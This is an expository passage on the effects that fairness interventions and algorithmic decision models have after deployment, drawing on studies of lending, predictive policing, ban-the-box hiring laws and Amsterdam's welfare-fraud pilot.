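An auditor may be unable to observe some outcomes, such as offences that never reach the police, but can check how far the conclusion depends on assumptions about them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony cases, simulating future offences under different assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to reoffending. Adding neighbourhood as a predictor made predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and number of past arrests. It improved predictions only if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

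## Predicting what happens after the model is deployed

Detection methods examine how a model turns inputs into decisions. The effects of those decisions on people also depend on whether borrowers repay, how applicants and competitors react, and what employers or officials do. A model's calculations need not represent any of these factors. Removing a proxy could therefore help people at one lender and harm people at another, even if both lenders' models used it in the same way.

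### The same proxy with opposite effects

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, make this precise with a simple formula for how lending changes a group's average credit score:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The sum covers every credit score x. Here π(x) is the share of the group with that score, τ(x) is the chance that the lender approves them, and Δ(x) is the expected change in their score if it does. An audit of the model examines τ, and applicants' records provide π, but Δ depends on what happens to borrowers after they receive the loan. A credit model may predict repayment, but its training data has no repayment records for the kinds of people the lender has always refused. It also does not model how a default affects a borrower.

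In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

The invented lender refuses only the 250 low-income applicants in South. If it stopped using postcode and approved everyone, the approval gap would fall from 30 percentage points to zero, and 200 of the 250 new borrowers would belong to group B. The effect on credit scores would depend on how many of the new borrowers repaid.

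| New borrowers who repay | Expected change per new borrower | Change in B's average score | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15 | −6 | −1.5 |
| 80% | +30 | +12 | +3 |

The postcode has the same association with group, influence on decisions and share of the gap in both rows, yet removing it lowers group B's average score in one and raises it in the other. The average also doesn't show how outcomes differ between borrowers. When 60% of the new borrowers repay, they gain 75 points each, but the other 40% lose more in total.

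The lender could also drop postcode and approve only people with high incomes. This would close the gap too, but by refusing 200 members of A and 50 members of B who would previously have got loans. An auditor who knows that postcode is a proxy still can't tell from that which of these rules the lender will choose.

Liu and colleagues applied their formula to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and White borrowers. In one simulation, the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it could profit only from people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers' scores rise on average when that chance is above two-thirds. A profit-seeking bank would therefore refuse some people who would benefit from a loan, and a rule that increased lending could help them. But requiring equal approval rates for both races increased lending so much that the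 average Black borrower's score fell. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average score. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average score.

If a bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, it will lend that group too little, which makes a fairness rule more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the lending rule that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. This would target the desired effect directly, but it requires a good estimate of Δ. Their figures of 75 and 150 are assumptions, and their formula assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

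### Effects over several rounds

Liu and colleagues study a single round of lending, but later rounds can change the conclusion. In the simulations of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. According to the paper, the best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions.

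Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy is also better for the lender, judging each policy on the population it creates. They consider disadvantaged applicants whose loans would just break even. If lending to these applicants makes them less costly to the lender in the next round than refusing them would, a lender that gives fairness little weight would lose less by giving it more weight. This result applies to policies that help the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. If a policy also equalises the groups by refusing more of the advantaged one, the lender benefits only if its gain on one group exceeds its loss on the other.

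Valdrighi and colleagues found such cases in simulations based on US credit scores. They also found that a lender that measures its performance by accuracy can benefit from making borrowers worse off. For example, if someone has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender has a 50% chance of being right whether it approves or refuses them. If a default reduces their chance of repaying another loan to 20%, the lender can refuse them next time with an 80% chance of being right. Rising accuracy after launch is therefore not good evidence that a policy is helping borrowers.

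### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence their own targets. They measure a model's error on the population that results from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

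Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the population that results from using the model, Z for a person from that population and ℓ for the error of the prediction. Ordinary training assumes that the population stays the same whatever the model does. In practice, firms often respond to changes by retraining on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₜ)

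Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it. Their example is a biased coin, but the same mathematics can describe a lender. Suppose that when the lender charges everyone the same interest rate, 62% of borrowers in South and 38% in North miss a payment. The lender then starts to set interest rates by predicted risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual rate of missed payments because the borrower is charged more interest, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2 points.

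A model trained on the old records predicts 62% for South, but the resulting interest rate raises the actual figure to 64.4%. Retraining raises the prediction to 64.4% and the actual figure to about 64.9%. Repeated retraining settles at 65% in South and 35% in North, and at those values the predictions match the actual figures in both regions.

Suppose a second lender's borrowers miss payments at rates of 65% and 35% in the two postcodes, whatever interest they pay. Both lenders have the same model and the same current records. If each stopped using postcode and charged everyone the same interest rate, the difference in missed-payment rates between postcodes would fall from 30 to 24 percentage points for the first lender and stay at 30 for the second. An auditor could distinguish the lenders only by finding out how changing interest rates affects missed payments.

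A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. The first lender would minimise its average squared error by predicting 70% for South, although only 66% of borrowers there would then miss a payment. The higher prediction moves the rate of missed payments further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Borrowers in South would be worse off under this model than under the stable one.

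Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function has a suitable shape and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining leads to the model with the highest possible error on the population that model creates. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this research, including methods that slow down retraining or protect underrepresented groups. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can be computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes they shape, and questions how valuable such predictions are.

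### Police patrols and the records they create

A model can also change its future training data without changing the outcome it predicts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem using PredPol, software that Los Angeles and other US cities used to decide where to send police. PredPol used past crime records for each area and no demographic information. But officers can only discover crime where they patrol, so the predictions affected which crimes entered the records.

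Ensign and colleagues represent this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, they draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, then put it back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance that the next ball they add represents area A is

nₐλₐ / (nₐλₐ + n_Bλ_B)

where the n's are the numbers of balls already in the urn and the λ's are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. An area with more balls gets more visits, which lead to more records and therefore more balls.

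In the urn model, if crime is equally common in areas A and B, the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting numbers and chance. If a visit has a 10% chance of discovering crime in A and an 11% chance in B, every patrol eventually goes to B, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only about 52% there.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported made the result less extreme but still wrong.

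Their solution is to discard more records from the areas that police visit most. Suppose officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, and record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine from each, which correctly indicates equal crime rates. In simulations with PredPol itself, predictions stayed close to the true rates with this correction but varied widely between runs without it.

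The system starts from the same records and uses location in the same way with or without the correction, so a proxy test on the first day would give the same result. The two versions differ in how later patrols affect the records. The simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, but real officers may not. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note, and this could weaken the loop.

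The same problem occurs outside policing. A welfare office that retrains a fraud model on its own investigations learns mainly from the people its earlier decisions selected.

### Hiding information from employers

Field studies of hiring show how people may react when they lose access to a proxy. In the United States, "ban-the-box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, but employers can still check later. One aim is to help Black men, who are more likely to have records. According to research cited in Agan and Starr's working paper *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), about 25% of Black people in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of others. A felony conviction therefore multiplies the odds that someone is Black by about four, as living in South does for the odds of belonging to group B.

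Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places adopted ban-the-box laws. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about convictions, so they could serve as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period.

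Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction. Before the laws, White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the difference grew to 43%. Agan and Starr think employers were using race to guess who had a record, and overestimating the difference in conviction rates. The working paper found some evidence that Black applicants without records lost callbacks and that White applicants with records gained them.

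The experiment provides strong evidence about callbacks from these employers, but it does not show who got jobs. Studies of employment have found less clear effects. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, used a national survey from 2004 to 2019 and found no consistent effect on employment among men without a four-year degree, whatever their race. Among Black men aged 25 to 34, the laws were associated with a fall in employment of three to four percentage points up to 2014, and then a rise of two points. Neither the fall nor the overall effect was significant at the 5% level, and Kaestner and Wang suspect that the early fall was spurious. They also note that the laws are hard to enforce. In one study they cite, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still asked about criminal records in 2016 despite a ban.

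*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* re-examined an influential study by Doleac and Hansen, which found that the laws reduced employment among minority men. After correcting errors in how the laws were coded, the paper still found a similar reduction in one national survey but no significant effect in a much larger one. These results can be consistent with the callback experiment, because many employers never asked about criminal records, others may have ignored the law, and applicants rejected by one employer could find work elsewhere.

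Some US states have also stopped employers from using credit reports, on which Black applicants have worse records on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by three percentage points. The working-paper version also found that involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers rose by four points, and this rise suggests that employers were choosing less suitable candidates. According to an early draft, summarised in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the researchers used a national survey and state unemployment-insurance records to compare places, periods and jobs that the bans covered with those they did not.

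Bartik and Nelson argue that the effect of hiding information depends on how accurate that information is compared with what remains. They estimate that employers learn less from interviews about Black applicants than about others, which makes credit reports more valuable to Black applicants even if their average credit is worse.

For example, suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups are suitable for a job, and the employer hires anyone with at least a two-thirds chance of being suitable. Interviews correctly judge 90% of group A but only 60% of group B. Credit reports correctly judge 80% of each group, independently of the interviews. With both sources, the employer hires everyone in A who does well in the interview and everyone in B with good credit, which is half of each group. If a law bans credit reports, the employer still hires half of A. But members of B who do well in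 the interview have only a 60% chance of being suitable, so the employer hires none of B.

*No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) reports that bans on employer credit checks increased employment in the areas with the lowest credit scores, particularly in higher-paying and government jobs. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience, and overall the bans left Black workers and people under 22 relatively worse off, including some of the people they were meant to help.

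The employers in these studies could often infer race from a name or observe it at an interview. A model without names or interview data could not respond in exactly the same way, but retraining could still increase the weight on other proxies, as it did with late-payment records. The studies are most relevant to models that advise a human decision-maker, who may replace the missing information with a guess.

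### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model much more thoroughly than Rotterdam had, and still failed to predict how it would behave in use. The model, Smart Check, estimated which welfare applications needed investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

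The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
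| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last two rows show opposite results. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. By this measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and even more biased against people with non-Western nationalities, whom it wrongly flagged almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

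To correct this, the city reweighted its training data by the method described earlier, so that a need for investigation was less closely linked to non-Western nationality. This almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did for almost all sensitive characteristics.

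In the summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In November 2023, the city announced the end of the pilot. It had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on outside advice.

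Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to the model's threshold, which was probably too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the test period, and investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance could also account for part of it, since the pilot was fairly small. The pilot is good evidence that a model can pass tests on old applications and fail on new ones, but it does not show that applicants changed their behaviour in response to the model.

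In the test data, full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and correcting the model by reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reducing bias against migrants overall could leave it in place for particular groups, such as migrant women.

### The case for using algorithms

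Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can examine a model's training data and objective, and rerun the model with one input changed. Human decision-makers may hide their reasons or not know them, and an auditor cannot repeat a past interview with a different applicant.

Amsterdam's experience partly supports this argument. While testing the model, the city examined its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had made no systematic attempt to correct this bias, and it went back to the same caseworkers after ending the pilot. The city had measured the model's errors within months and could stop using the model, but it had no similar way to end its caseworkers' bias.

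*Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) proposes that regulators test a lender's pricing rule on a simulated population before launch and compare the resulting prices between groups. This test measures the combined effect of all the inputs, so regulators do not need to decide which ones are proxies.

The gap in approval rates between groups depends on the population to which a rule is applied. In the invented lender's city, 80% of A lives in North and 80% of B lives in South. In a less segregated city, where these shares are 60%, the same rule would approve 80% of A and 70% of B, so the gap would be 10 points instead of 30. A regulator could calculate both results before the lender approved anyone.

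A simulation can also include people's reactions, as Fuster and colleagues' study did for competition between mortgage lenders, but someone has to specify those reactions. For the invented lender, the simulation could predict that new borrowers' scores will rise or fall, depending on the repayment rate the regulator assumes. Running it with several rates at least shows which assumption needs evidence.

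### What a proxy finding can predict

A proxy finding is most useful for predicting a model's immediate effects. An auditor who has the invented lender's rule and its applicants' records can tell which applicants the lender will refuse at first, and which of those would qualify with a different postcode. If the rule changes and the applicants stay the same, the auditor can also work out which applicants will get a different decision.

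The finding also helps predict which applicants have a reason to change their behavior. A low-income applicant in South would gain from using a relative's address in North, while a high-income applicant would gain nothing. Whether people do this depends on how easy it is and whether the lender checks addresses. If many did, postcode would become a weaker proxy for group membership, and an audit based on older records would be out of date.

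Predictions about later effects need evidence from a trial. The random trial of 50 loans in the previous section would usually distinguish a 60% repayment rate from an 80% one. If the lender also compared the borrowers' credit scores with those of the 200 applicants it still refused, it would learn whether refusal leaves people's scores unchanged, as Liu and colleagues assume. The result would take time, since their data covered defaults over a period of 18 to 24 months.

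A trial of 50 loans would not show how rival lenders or landlords would react if every lender changed its rule. To study these wider effects, a regulator could introduce the change in some cities before others and compare them, much as researchers have done with ban-the-box laws. The regulator would have to check that lenders were following the new rule, because otherwise a lack of effect could mean that lenders had barely changed their decisions.

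Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. If so, monitoring must continue after launch. Like the audits in the previous section, it needs to use a separate measure of what the programme is meant to achieve and include people the model did not select. A welfare office could investigate a small random sample of unflagged applications, and a police force could send some patrols to areas chosen at random.

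Monitoring is more useful if an organisation decides beforehand what result would make it stop using the model. Amsterdam had set two tests for its pilot, whether the model was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. When the model failed both, some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve it, but the city official responsible ended the pilot.
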